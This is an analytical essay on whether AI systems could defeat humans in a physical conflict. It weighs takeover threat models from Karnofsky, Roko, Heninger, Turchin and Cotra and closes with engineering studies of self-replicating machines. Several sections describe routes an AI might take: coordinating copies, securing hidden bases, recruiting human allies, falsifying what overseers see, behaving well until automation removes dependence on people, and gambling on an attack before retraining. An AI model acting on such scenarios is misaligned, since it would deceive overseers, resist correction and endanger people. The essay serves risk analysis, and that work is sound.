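# Could machines defeat humans in a physical conflict? Endurance, self-replication and the sabotage of AI infrastructure

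## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI systems could defeat humans by physical force. The usual worry is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Such a system is software that runs on chips, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repair, all of which people currently provide. A physical conflict would therefore depend heavily on how long each side can keep going, how quickly and cheaply it can replace what it loses, and how much the breakdown of power grids, data centres and supply chains would harm it.

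Whether an AI would ever want such a conflict is a separate question. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems coordinate against humanity and considers how the fight would go. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, took the same approach in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team asked only whether an attempt could succeed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the 2026 international safety report that some experts call the wider scenario of losing control of AI implausible, while others find it likely enough to worry about.

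### What would count as winning

Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that the machines could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. This definition is too broad for judging evidence, because killing everyone is far harder than ruling everyone, and the machines' own survival may be easier than either.

Humans would be hard to drive to extinction because they are numerous and live almost everywhere. Vermeer points out that an event that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Evidence that machines could win battles or wreck a country's economy therefore falls well short of evidence that they could cause extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require any argument for extinction to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all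 fail, and they don't treat evidence for one step as evidence for the next.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of causing it, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to get human help while hiding its actions, and the capacity to continue without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the collapse of society, and somebody or something would have to keep pursuing them.

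Seizing control requires much less killing. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer on the forum LessWrong, uses the Dutch surrender in the Second World War as a comparison. About 1,150 deaths in a country of 9 million, or roughly one inhabitant in 8,000, were enough to make further resistance look pointless. It seems right that an attacker who wants obedience has to break the ability or the will to resist, and can leave nearly everyone alive. But the Dutch surrendered to a human state, and most of them could expect to survive the occupation. People who believed that the machines meant to kill them all would have less reason to stop fighting.

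Control requires political staying power. The machines would have to detect resistance, punish or outbid it, and keep essential people at work. They might gain much of this control before any fighting. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that very capable AI systems are likely to end up running important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act. In that case, a physical conflict would begin when humans tried to take them back.

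The least ambitious outcome is survival, in which the machines neither kill nor rule humanity but humans cannot get rid of them. Official definitions of "loss of control" come close to this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, separate two ideas that such definitions combine. They grade cases on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and on persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A surviving AI could score low on severity and very high on persistence.

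To survive, an AI needs hardware that humans can't find, can't reach or don't dare to attack, and a way to replace that hardware as it wears out. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

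Both sides can also lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If an AI brought down the power grid and lost its own power as a result, it would do terrible harm without winning.

### What an AI runs on

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers. It needs continuous electricity, cooling equipment, network connections, and staff with spare parts. If the power fails and the backup runs out, the computers stop, and so does any AI that runs only on them.

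AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best-known kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. A chip needs steady power, cooling, memory and a working computer around it, and it eventually has to be replaced. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years in ordinary use. An owner who could not buy replacements might make the chips last longer by keeping them cool and running them at lighter loads.

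Successors come from a chip factory, usually called a fab. A fab uses lithography machines to print patterns with light on thin discs of very pure silicon, and etches and coats the discs repeatedly until they carry working circuits. This requires extremely clean air and water, many special chemicals and gases, uninterrupted power, machines that only a few firms can build, and people with the right skills. AI Impacts stresses that much of the know-how exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy. Such know-how is usually called tacit knowledge.

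Losing its power supply affects an AI within minutes or days. If every chip fab in the world were lost, existing chips would keep running, and the AI would be affected only over years, as chips failed and could not be replaced.

### Three starting positions

The machines' strength at the start of a conflict matters as much as their goals. Three situations cover most cases.

An AI may depend on infrastructure that humans maintain for their own reasons, as AI does today. However capable it is on a computer network, it needs humans to run the power plants and make the spare parts. An AI Impacts post calls it "suicide" for an AI in this position to kill all humans. A reader's reply under the post objects, with some justification, that the author never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies. For example, the AI could live for a time on what humans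 left behind. That would give it time, though nobody has shown that it would be enough to build a chip industry.

Alternatively, people may serve the AI. They may believe in it, work for money, or not know who their employer is. Karnofsky adds threats and blackmail, and describes human allies who rent servers and buy property for the AI so that its headquarters looks like any other business. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, Cotra and Lee consider workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. AI-directed human labour of this kind lets an AI do physical work without robots, but it also gives the AI the weaknesses of an employer or a tyrant, since workers can quit, talk, strike or rebel. AI Impacts observes that persuading or coercing everyone with the skills to keep the whole supply chain going, across many countries, is far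 harder than winning over a small chosen group.

The AI is in the strongest position when it has its own industry, a machine civilisation made up of the AI systems and the robots, power plants, mines and factories that run and reproduce them. Humans can then no longer wait for things to break. AI Impacts expects that people would notice an AI building such an industry, because making semiconductors is much harder to conceal than a bad intention. That is true of a secret project, but it is less reassuring if companies build the automated mines and factories themselves, openly and for profit, before anyone has a reason to object.

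An AI's position can change during a conflict. It might start with human helpers and use them to build robots, or it might lose its factories and have to rely on people who will still work for it.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the clearest definition of the strongest position in a newsletter post of January 2026. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". She offered the term as a replacement for the vague "artificial general intelligence".

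The definition covers a great deal of work. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the grid and the buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips, and build data centres and new power sources. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution from their own factories and with hazards such as geomagnetic storms. A system could excel at every task on a screen and still lack the capacity to maintain itself in the physical world, which Yamakawa (2024) likewise treats as fundamentally different from intelligence.

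Deployment matters as well as capability. Cotra says AI systems might be capable of running the whole chain while humans still did some of the work, such as building power plants. If everyone died at that point, the AI systems might not be able to get robots into place before the grid failed. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are.

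Cotra thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would take themselves down as well. An AI indifferent to its own future is an exception, which AI Impacts concedes by comparing the case to murder-suicide. Cotra doesn't set the same condition for seizing control. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while they still depended on humans for key physical tasks.

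For that reason she also proposes weaker versions of the milestone, in which the AI population still needs some humans. These versions vary in how many people it needs (a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000) and how skilled they must be, from fab engineers down to untrained people who follow instructions through an earpiece. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, but says nobody has done the detailed mapping that would confirm it. The number matters in a conflict because an AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep a large society functioning and obedient, while one that needs a thousand could manage with a small group of defectors or captives. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debates her in the interview, expects full self-sufficiency decades later than she does and doubts that the number could fall to mere thousands.

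In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three further steps by how output would change if the humans or the AI systems were removed. At "adequacy", machines can just barely produce something by themselves, so removing the humans would reduce output by less than 100 percent. At "parity", removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left, as is already the case in chess. In the production of AI itself, from power plants to chips, self-sufficiency begins roughly at adequacy. An AI population at that stage could just manage to keep itself going without people, but it might be far too slow and fragile to win a war against them.

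### Closure, doubling time and attrition rate

Three quantities describe how well a population of machines can sustain itself.

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply itself. A smallholding that grows its own food, saves its own seed and breeds its own animals has high closure, but it still depends on outside suppliers for salt, needles and tools. If a robot weighs 100 kilograms and the robot economy can make 90 percent of that weight, every new robot needs 10 kilograms of parts from outside. At 99 percent it needs 1 kilogram, so the same stock of imported parts is enough for ten times as many robots.

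Measuring by weight, however, can overstate how self-sufficient the machines are, because the hardest parts to make are often among the lightest. Jack Clark summarises a plan for industry on the Moon with six generations of manufacturing. The first produces gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, and the settlement doesn't make all its electronics locally until the sixth.

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Savings that earn 7 percent a year double in about ten years. Cotra's example in the interview is a factory sector that makes 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after. If that pace held, ten doublings would multiply yearly production by 1,024, taking it past a million after a decade. Whether any real industry could sustain that pace is an empirical question.

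The attrition rate is the share of a stock lost each year to wear, accident or attack. A taxi firm that scraps 20 of its 100 cars every year has an attrition rate of 20 percent and must buy 20 cars a year to keep its fleet the same size. The GPU lifetime given by AI Impacts implies a loss of about 14 to 20 percent a year. Lee imagines a robot that wears out much faster, with an elbow motor that fails after a week. If nobody could repair it, a factory would have to deliver 52 robots a year to keep one working.

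Attrition and growth combine in a simple way. If machines build new machines at a yearly rate *b*, as a fraction of the existing stock, and lose them at a rate *a*, the stock grows at the rate *b* − *a*, and

doubling time ≈ 0.69 / (*b* − *a*).

With *b* at 0.7 and no losses, the stock doubles in about a year. With losses of 0.2, doubling takes 1.4 years. If losses reach 0.7, growth stops, and above that the stock shrinks. An opponent therefore only needs to keep losses above production for long enough, not destroy every machine. It can do this by raising *a* or by cutting off the outside parts that *b* depends on. The second option disappears at 100 percent closure, because the machines then need no outside parts.

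### Setting advanced nanotechnology aside

Many accounts of an AI takeover rely on advanced nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of objects and copy themselves quickly. Cotra, for example, imagines AI systems that eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Such machines would have almost complete closure anywhere on Earth and a doubling time so short that attrition would hardly matter. If they doubled every three hours and nothing ran short, one gram of them would become a thousand tonnes in under four days. They would not need mines, fabs or a power grid, and they would have no long supply chain to interrupt. Evidence about drones, damaged substations or chip shortages would then be of very little use in predicting who wins.

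It is disputed whether anyone could build them. Bacteria show that self-copying at this scale is physically possible, but not that an engineer could design a version that makes whatever its owner wants. Lee compares this to flight. Aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks that smart enough AI would probably work something out, but that it might take a different technological paradigm and decades of development. Cotra finds it hard to assign a very low probability to a shortcut through small semi-biological replicators, which might even arrive before capable robots. Underlying this is a disagreement about how quickly minds far beyond the human level could discover radically new technology.

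Assuming that advanced nanotechnology is absent limits the question to the part on which there is evidence. Karnofsky uses a similarly restrictive assumption when he argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could still win through numbers and resources. The assumption puts the machines at a disadvantage, so if they could win with ordinary robots and factories, fast replicators would make winning easier. A finding that humans would win holds only while no such replicators exist.

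## Arguments for and against a machine victory

If machines can't replicate themselves quickly, anyone who argues that they would win has to explain how software could acquire physical force by ordinary means. Several writers have tried, and others have replied that it can't happen, or at least not in the order people usually imagine. They all argue from a chain of premises, without measurements, and usually one premise is much harder to accept than the rest.

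### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky wrote his Cold Takes essay for readers who doubt that a superintelligence could conjure up unheard-of weapons. He finds that story plausible but unnecessary. In his own version, each AI is only about as able as a skilled person working remotely from a computer:

1. The computing power that trained the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.
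2. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and make their own software more efficient, until there were billions of them.
3. They would coordinate with one another against humanity.
4. They could obtain property and servers that humans could not shut down.
5. From there they could build, or take control of, enough military equipment to overpower everyone else.

The number of copies comes from a calculation based on Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would take. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ elementary calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (roughly 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to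 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

These inputs are rough. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would reduce the population to 30 million. But he says that using all of the report's central assumptions, under which human-level AI arrives later than his date of about 2036, would give a larger number than his. The argument doesn't depend much on which number is right, because even 30 million skilled workers would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 100 to 1.

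They would, however, have no bodies and would run on computers that belong to somebody else. Karnofsky accepts that if the attack became obvious, humans could strike the few places that house most of the servers and drastically cut the number of AIs. His argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that the AIs could get a secure base. He suggests that human allies could buy property for one, or that AI systems could take over a company's servers while appearing to work hard for its profits. If they already operated drones for an army, they might defend territory outright or strike a deal with a government.

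A base like this could then make money, add factories and build up enough weapons to make an attack look unwise. Karnofsky compares it to the many small countries that larger ones hesitate to attack. The comparison works for deterrence but not for supply, since a small country with a strong army usually still trades with its neighbours. An AI base under embargo would have to rely on its stock of chips and spare parts until it could make its own.

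Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. He describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. One escaped system could copy itself, earn money and rent more machines through a few human allies, and to outsiders this might look like an ordinary trading firm.

The other large assumption is that the AIs coordinate, which Karnofsky stipulates without arguing for it. He argues that if AIs everywhere act together, it doesn't help that many companies and governments have their own AI, because only each side's total strength counts. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Kraus (2025) doubts that the AIs would all be on the same side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to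 win easily. Kraus replies that by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and that their alignment with human interests might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. He adds that every obstacle to a takeover is also a place to put a defence. For instance, AI companies can tighten their security, and cheap language models can check a more powerful system's output for signs of malice.

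### People in place of robots

Human allies could sign leases for the machines and do the physical work that robots can't yet do. Karnofsky thinks some people would join in return for a sincere promise of better treatment once the machines ruled, and that threats might win over political leaders or the heads of AI companies.

How far this goes depends on how many people the work takes, and Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about that. Cotra pictures millions of robots doing most of the physical work while a few thousand people do the rest, much as workers in a nearly automatic factory still pick things up and put them down.

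Lee answers that the gaps are scattered across the world. A robot may do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1 percent, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. He thinks a modern economy could need tens of millions of these people. He agrees that a society of people taking instructions through earpieces becomes possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that the people would put up with it.

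Lee's argument about geography seems to me the stronger consideration if the AI wants to keep today's industry going. It matters less if the AI needs a few hundred people for a year or two, to guard a building and assemble its first robots.

### Ordinary weapons and the conquistadors

The writer who posts as Roko goes further than Karnofsky in one respect and less far in another. His AI is vastly more intelligent than people, but its weapons are dull. Roko (2023), in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, contrasts the killer network of the *Terminator* films with the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme while technicians looked at false readings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

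1. A superhuman AI could quietly gain control of the systems at all the leading AI companies.
2. Firms and governments would let it automate their economies and armies, because any that refused would fall behind.
3. Once it ran everything, it could falsify what its human overseers saw.
4. Humanity's real defence lies in organisations such as governments and militaries, and individuals could hardly resist once those had fallen.
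5. Drones, cyberweapons and other ordinary weapons, used with superior strategy, are enough to bring those organisations down.

Roko says the hard step is "automating the economy, not actually killing us", since the AI would not want to inherit an economy that needed the labor of people it had just killed. This makes his thesis a good deal weaker than it first appears, because drones and cunning are enough only after machines have taken over production and much of the military. He allows "a few years" for that without explaining the figure.

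One commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* objected that the story would never reach its last step if people kept control of the robot factories and armed drones, or if several AIs held each other in check. Another called the post exploratory engineering, a self-contained sketch of something possible that rests on assumptions almost nobody expects to hold. A third argued that the automation step could be easier, because the AI could ignore food, films and medicine and automate only computers, transport, mining and weapons.

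Roko cites the Spanish conquest of Mexico to show that a war can be lopsided without magic. He argues that the Spaniards' gunpowder, steel and resistance to disease together upset a delicate political balance. Hernando Cortés set out in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how Francisco Pizarro's men in Peru ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa while an army of about 40,000 was stationed nearby.

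But strategy and weapons only partly explain the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the city's fall as much to the epidemic as to Spanish arms and planning. Cortés also had new Indian allies, not just 600 men, when he retook the city after a three-month siege, as Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* notes. Pizarro's force likewise used quarrels among the Incas to find local partners on the way to Cuzco.

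Kokotajlo (2020) had already drawn the parallel with AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, but warned that he was no historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In his third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean without an epidemic to help him. That weakens the idea that disease was essential, though holding ports is a much smaller feat than conquering an empire.

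For machines, the most useful part of the analogy with Cortés is his need for allies. An outsider with few bodies of its own can topple a state that has enough enemies at home. An AI would also share the Spaniards' immunity, since no human disease would affect it. But the analogy can't support a prediction of extermination, because the Spaniards wanted subjects. Cortés went on to rule thousands of square miles as something like a feudal lord, with the inhabitants still working the land.

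Roko's other comparison is with chimpanzees. Humans have killed about 80 percent of them in a century without planning to, mostly through habitat loss, poaching and disease. This fits a slow displacement by a growing machine economy better than a war. The comparison also leaves out that machines depend on people for electricity, as humans never did on chimpanzees.

### Killing the people who keep the power on

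Jeffrey Heninger's essay for AI Impacts starts from that dependence. Yudkowsky had compared losing to a powerful AI with everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger replies that this describes how humans could lose, but not how the AI could win:

1. An AI runs on a power grid and a chip industry that people maintain.
2. Killing those people would destroy the system that sustains the AI.
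3. The AI could not be confident of replacing them unless it had first tested its ability to do their work.
4. Humans could detect such tests far more easily than they could detect a hidden bad intention.
5. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would not gamble on skills it had never tried.

The first two premises are clearly true of AI today, so the argument depends mostly on the need for testing. Heninger argues that even perfect robotic hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still can't do these jobs without long practice. He adds that humans might order the test themselves by asking an AI to design a self-replicating spacecraft, a request he calls obviously dangerous.

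An AI without long-term goals might not mind being destroyed, but Heninger thinks it would also have less reason to attack, since the usual explanation for an AI seizing power is that power serves long-term goals.

Heninger's claim about gambling assumes that an AI would be choosing between a risky attack and a safe future. But an AI that expected its developers to delete or retrain it next month would have no safe future to protect, so it might accept poor odds. It also wouldn't have to make chips right away if it could run for a time on what humans left behind. The argument suggests that an early surprise attack would be a desperate act, but it doesn't rule out an AI desperate enough to try one.

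### The reply that an AI could wait

People who fear a takeover can accept nearly everything Heninger says. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book, according to The Spectator, that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Their side needs only the word "first":

1. An AI able to plan a takeover can also work out that it needs the grid and the chip industry.
2. Companies will automate the production of AI for their own profit.
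3. An AI that behaves well in the meantime therefore gets robots and factories without having to hide anything.
4. Once it can do without people, it no longer has Heninger's reason to spare them.

If companies automated openly, they would themselves carry out the tests that Heninger expects humans to notice. A chip company that trained an AI to run its factory, for example, would report this to its shareholders as a success.

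Cotra supports the commercial premise by arguing that AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate as soon as machines can do the work. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, because the AI companies could buy or build any part of the supply chain that lagged. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years.

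Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee asks whether a factory would run much faster without its staff, because the incentive would be modest if it only saved some thousands of salaries. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building many more factories, which chip makers now struggle to do. Lee's doubts come from reporting on machines such as Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. Six years ago they seemed ready to spread everywhere, and as far as he can tell they needed no major breakthrough, but they still haven't spread that widely.

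Waiting is also risky for the AI, because during those years people might discover its intentions and would certainly replace it with newer models. Waiting works only if later generations of AI share the same aims, or are willing to honour a bargain they never made. I think this is the least secure part of the reply. Karnofsky imagines that the AIs mostly behave well and that the world keeps using them despite scattered incidents. Kraus thinks visible disruption on the way to superintelligence could alarm the public enough to bring about new rules.

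### Turchin's hidden economy

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks of human extinction, agrees with Heninger about dependence and with Roko about ordinary technology. The title of his post states the position: *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. His argument is this:

1. An AI that wants to kill everyone and survive needs an industry that runs without people.
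2. Nanotechnology would be the fastest and best-hidden industry of that kind, but ordinary robots that build robots could also do the job.
3. Other states could see and bomb a half-built robot industry, so the AI would first have to take secret control of a country and rule through human puppets.
4. The industry would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy and include data centres that could survive retaliation.
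5. The AI would then attack with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones in combination, because no one of them would kill everybody.

The argument depends on the required scale, and Turchin acknowledges that hiding something so large "could be difficult". He expects a tendency to build underground, which rules out sunlight as an energy source. He regards chip factories as the main obstacle and suggests that the construction might take around a year.

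These claims are hard to reconcile. An industry that began at a thousandth the size of the world economy would need ten doublings to match it. To do that in a year, it would have to double about every five weeks, and Turchin gives no reason to think that factories and mines can double that fast. All the energy it used would also turn into heat, which it would have to release without anyone noticing.

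Turchin's estimate of the scale may be too high, though. A machine industry doesn't need farms, schools or hospitals, and it wouldn't have to match the world's output if its opponents had already lost the ability to organise. A smaller industry would be easier to hide, but it would produce fewer replacements once someone found it and started bombing it. If companies build the robots openly, the AI has to hide only its intentions. Most of the difficulty Turchin describes then disappears, and his argument becomes a version of the waiting reply that describes the ending in more detail.

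### When machines outclass people at production

The AI in the waiting reply strikes when it can barely manage alone. Cotra describes a later point, at which the fight would hardly be a fight. She calls it AI production supremacy: the entire chain from power plants to chips would produce more if the people left. In her post on Planned Obsolescence she reasons as follows:

1. To reach that point, AI systems and robots would have to master an extremely wide range of physical and scientific skills.
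2. Machines with those skills would beat humans at practically any physical contest with an objectively measurable result.
3. By then every country would rely entirely on an automated military.
4. AI systems could therefore take over the world easily if they wanted to.

She counts a result as measurable if one could explain the goal to an alien and the alien could judge whether it had been achieved. Launching something into space, mining ore and blowing something up all qualify. She writes that humans would be "worse than useless" at such tasks.

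The step from production to war is plausible because large-scale war consumes what industry makes, but it is a separate step. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post mainly about software engineering, treats it as separate and lists strategy, tactics and logistics alongside mining and manufacturing. It gives late 2034 as the median forecast for when AI will matter more than people both in making AI and in winning wars. It also reports Cotra's median forecast of mid-2032 for parity in production alone. Supremacy is a higher bar than parity, so it would come later on either view.

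Cotra's argument depends more heavily on the claim about automated militaries than its brief treatment suggests. If every army consists of machines and the machines act together, humans have nothing left to fight with, and a machine victory could fairly be called "trivial". If the machines of rival countries remain loyal to different owners, an AI that rebelled would face opponents as capable as itself, and the human side could win even though people contributed nothing useful to the war. The machines' skill in production does not determine whether they would act together or stay loyal to different owners.

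### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as the size of the smallest industry that can reproduce its own chips, robots and power supply. If that industry would fit on a few guarded sites, Karnofsky's secure base is believable and Turchin's hidden economy is much less far-fetched. If it needs thousands of specialised suppliers, an AI that breaks with humanity early has to keep a large part of human society working.

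The speed of growth matters just as much, because an opponent who notices a robot industry will have some months or years to act. An industry that doubles every five weeks leads to a different war than one that doubles every five years. The rate at which robots break down also matters, and it is Lee's main reason for expecting people to remain necessary.

The outcome could also depend on which side lasts longer when infrastructure fails. Heninger's argument is strongest if a grid would fail within days of losing its staff and nobody could restart it without them, and weaker if a few power plants and data centres could run for years on stored parts. Cities also depend on the grid, so an attack that shut it down to stop the machines might starve the people who ordered it.

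Roko's claim that ordinary weapons would be enough depends on how well drones and robots fight soldiers who adapt, and on how much the machines cost to replace. The route to power he describes, and part of Karnofsky's, also assumes that AI systems can break into well-defended computers and stay there unnoticed. Whether AIs built for rival owners would join forces is harder to test, and counting factories or drones can't settle it.

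## Engineering studies of self-replicating machines

Nobody has measured how small an industry could be and still reproduce its own chips, robots and power supply. But mathematicians and engineers have worked on related problems since the late 1940s, beginning with whether a machine can copy itself.

### Von Neumann's scheme

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study on space factories, sets out some old arguments that a machine can't copy itself. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Cars, for example, can't build the assembly line that made them. A more serious argument is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. If the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

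The mathematician John von Neumann found a way out with four components, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe as follows:

- A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, sets the other two to work in the right order.
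- A tape carries the description of A, B and C.

Reproduction takes three steps:

1. C starts B, which makes two copies of the tape.
2. C gives one copy to A, which uses it up in building a new A, B and C.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine has to use the tape both as instructions and as something to copy. If it only followed the instructions, it would build a new constructor, copier and controller with no tape, and that offspring couldn't reproduce, while copying alone would produce only another tape. The design avoids the endless regress because the tape describes A, B and C but not itself. B copies the tape for the offspring without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to build proteins and copying it to pass on.

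If the tape also describes an additional device, every descendant inherits it. Damage to the description of A, B or C, however, tends to produce a machine that can't reproduce.

Von Neumann proved his result for an abstract model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. He described the physical version only informally, as a machine that floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up one by one, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together. The machine doesn't have to make these parts, because the sea supplies them finished. How impressive any self-replicating machine is depends on what its builders supply. NASA gives an extreme case, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete.

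### What robots have copied so far

By that standard, the demonstrations are modest. Borgue and Hein reviewed them in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) and found that the only existing self-replicating hardware consisted of parts that assemble themselves. In the simplest kind, which Lionel Penrose described in 1959, passive pieces link up when something shakes them. Another machine had four different components and put them together by following tracks. Robots that two research groups reported in *Nature* in 2005 also built copies of themselves from prefabricated parts. In every case, people made the components that the machine assembled.

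*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post proposing a small automated workshop called an Autofac, argues that such machines also do nothing useful. The Autofac would buy whatever it could not make, sell custom parts to customers, and build another Autofac when it had time. It could multiply quickly even with low closure, as long as its suppliers kept delivering.

Other engineers have tried to make the components that earlier robots were given. *Are self replicating machines feasible* reports preliminary work on motors and electronics that a 3D printer could make from lunar materials. Its conclusion that self-replicating machines are "within reach" is a forecast based on these early components. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still describes large self-replicating machines as something humanity has not yet built but soon could.

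### A factory on the Moon

The most ambitious design came out of a 1979 NASA working group that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, reports that this would take 6,000 years with a factory that could not copy itself and less than 20 with one that could. The difference is so large because the copies would also make copies. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 8,192 after 13 years, and together they could do 6,000 years of one factory's work in about nine months.

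NASA held a ten-week study in the summer of 1980. The organisers had meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but the agency's head, Robert Frosch, came in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants then formed their own team. One of them was Robert Freitas, so the 2004 survey is partly an author's account of his own work.

The team's design starts with a 100-ton "seed". Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make slabs for a floor. Mining robots dig soil from a ring around the site and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements. Other machines turn these into castings, wire and electronics, and assembly robots fit the parts together into new machines. A roof of solar cells covers the site and expands with it. The seed would be 120 metres across and need 1.7 megawatts.

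The team wanted full closure, meaning that the factory would make all its own materials, parts and energy. Freitas and Merkle point out that earlier studies had assumed 90 to 96 percent closure at most. Earth would supply only the seed and some of the instructions, which human operators could send remotely. The design included a chip plant with a mass of about 7 tons and a power draw of 20 kilowatts. But chips were far simpler in 1980 than the processors that run AI today, so the 7-ton figure can't be used to estimate what a machine civilisation would need.

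The most careful part of the study concerns chemical elements. For each element, the team calculated an extraction ratio, which is the number of kilograms of soil the factory has to process for every kilogram of machine it builds:

extraction ratio = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × extraction efficiency).

NASA lists lunar soil as 13.2 percent iron and 14.4 parts per million copper, and assumes that the factory recovers 93 percent of each element. A machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron. If it were also 1 percent copper, it would need about 750 kilograms to supply the copper. Since the factory can extract every element from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much soil is needed.

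On this measure, a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. A simplified design with 18 elements would need only 45. In either case, the first 90 percent of closure required 14 kilograms or less, and the last few percent multiplied the amount of soil by between ten and a thousand. The team therefore thought it might be more economical to import the last 5 or 10 percent from Earth, as "vitamins".

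The study assumed its often-cited figures of a 100-ton seed and a one-year replication time rather than deriving them. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose 100 tons because NASA could plausibly land that much, many subsystems seemed to scale badly below that size, and earlier studies and public statements had used similar figures. It chose one year for similar reasons. Economic data on existing industries are a better guide to how fast machines could multiply.

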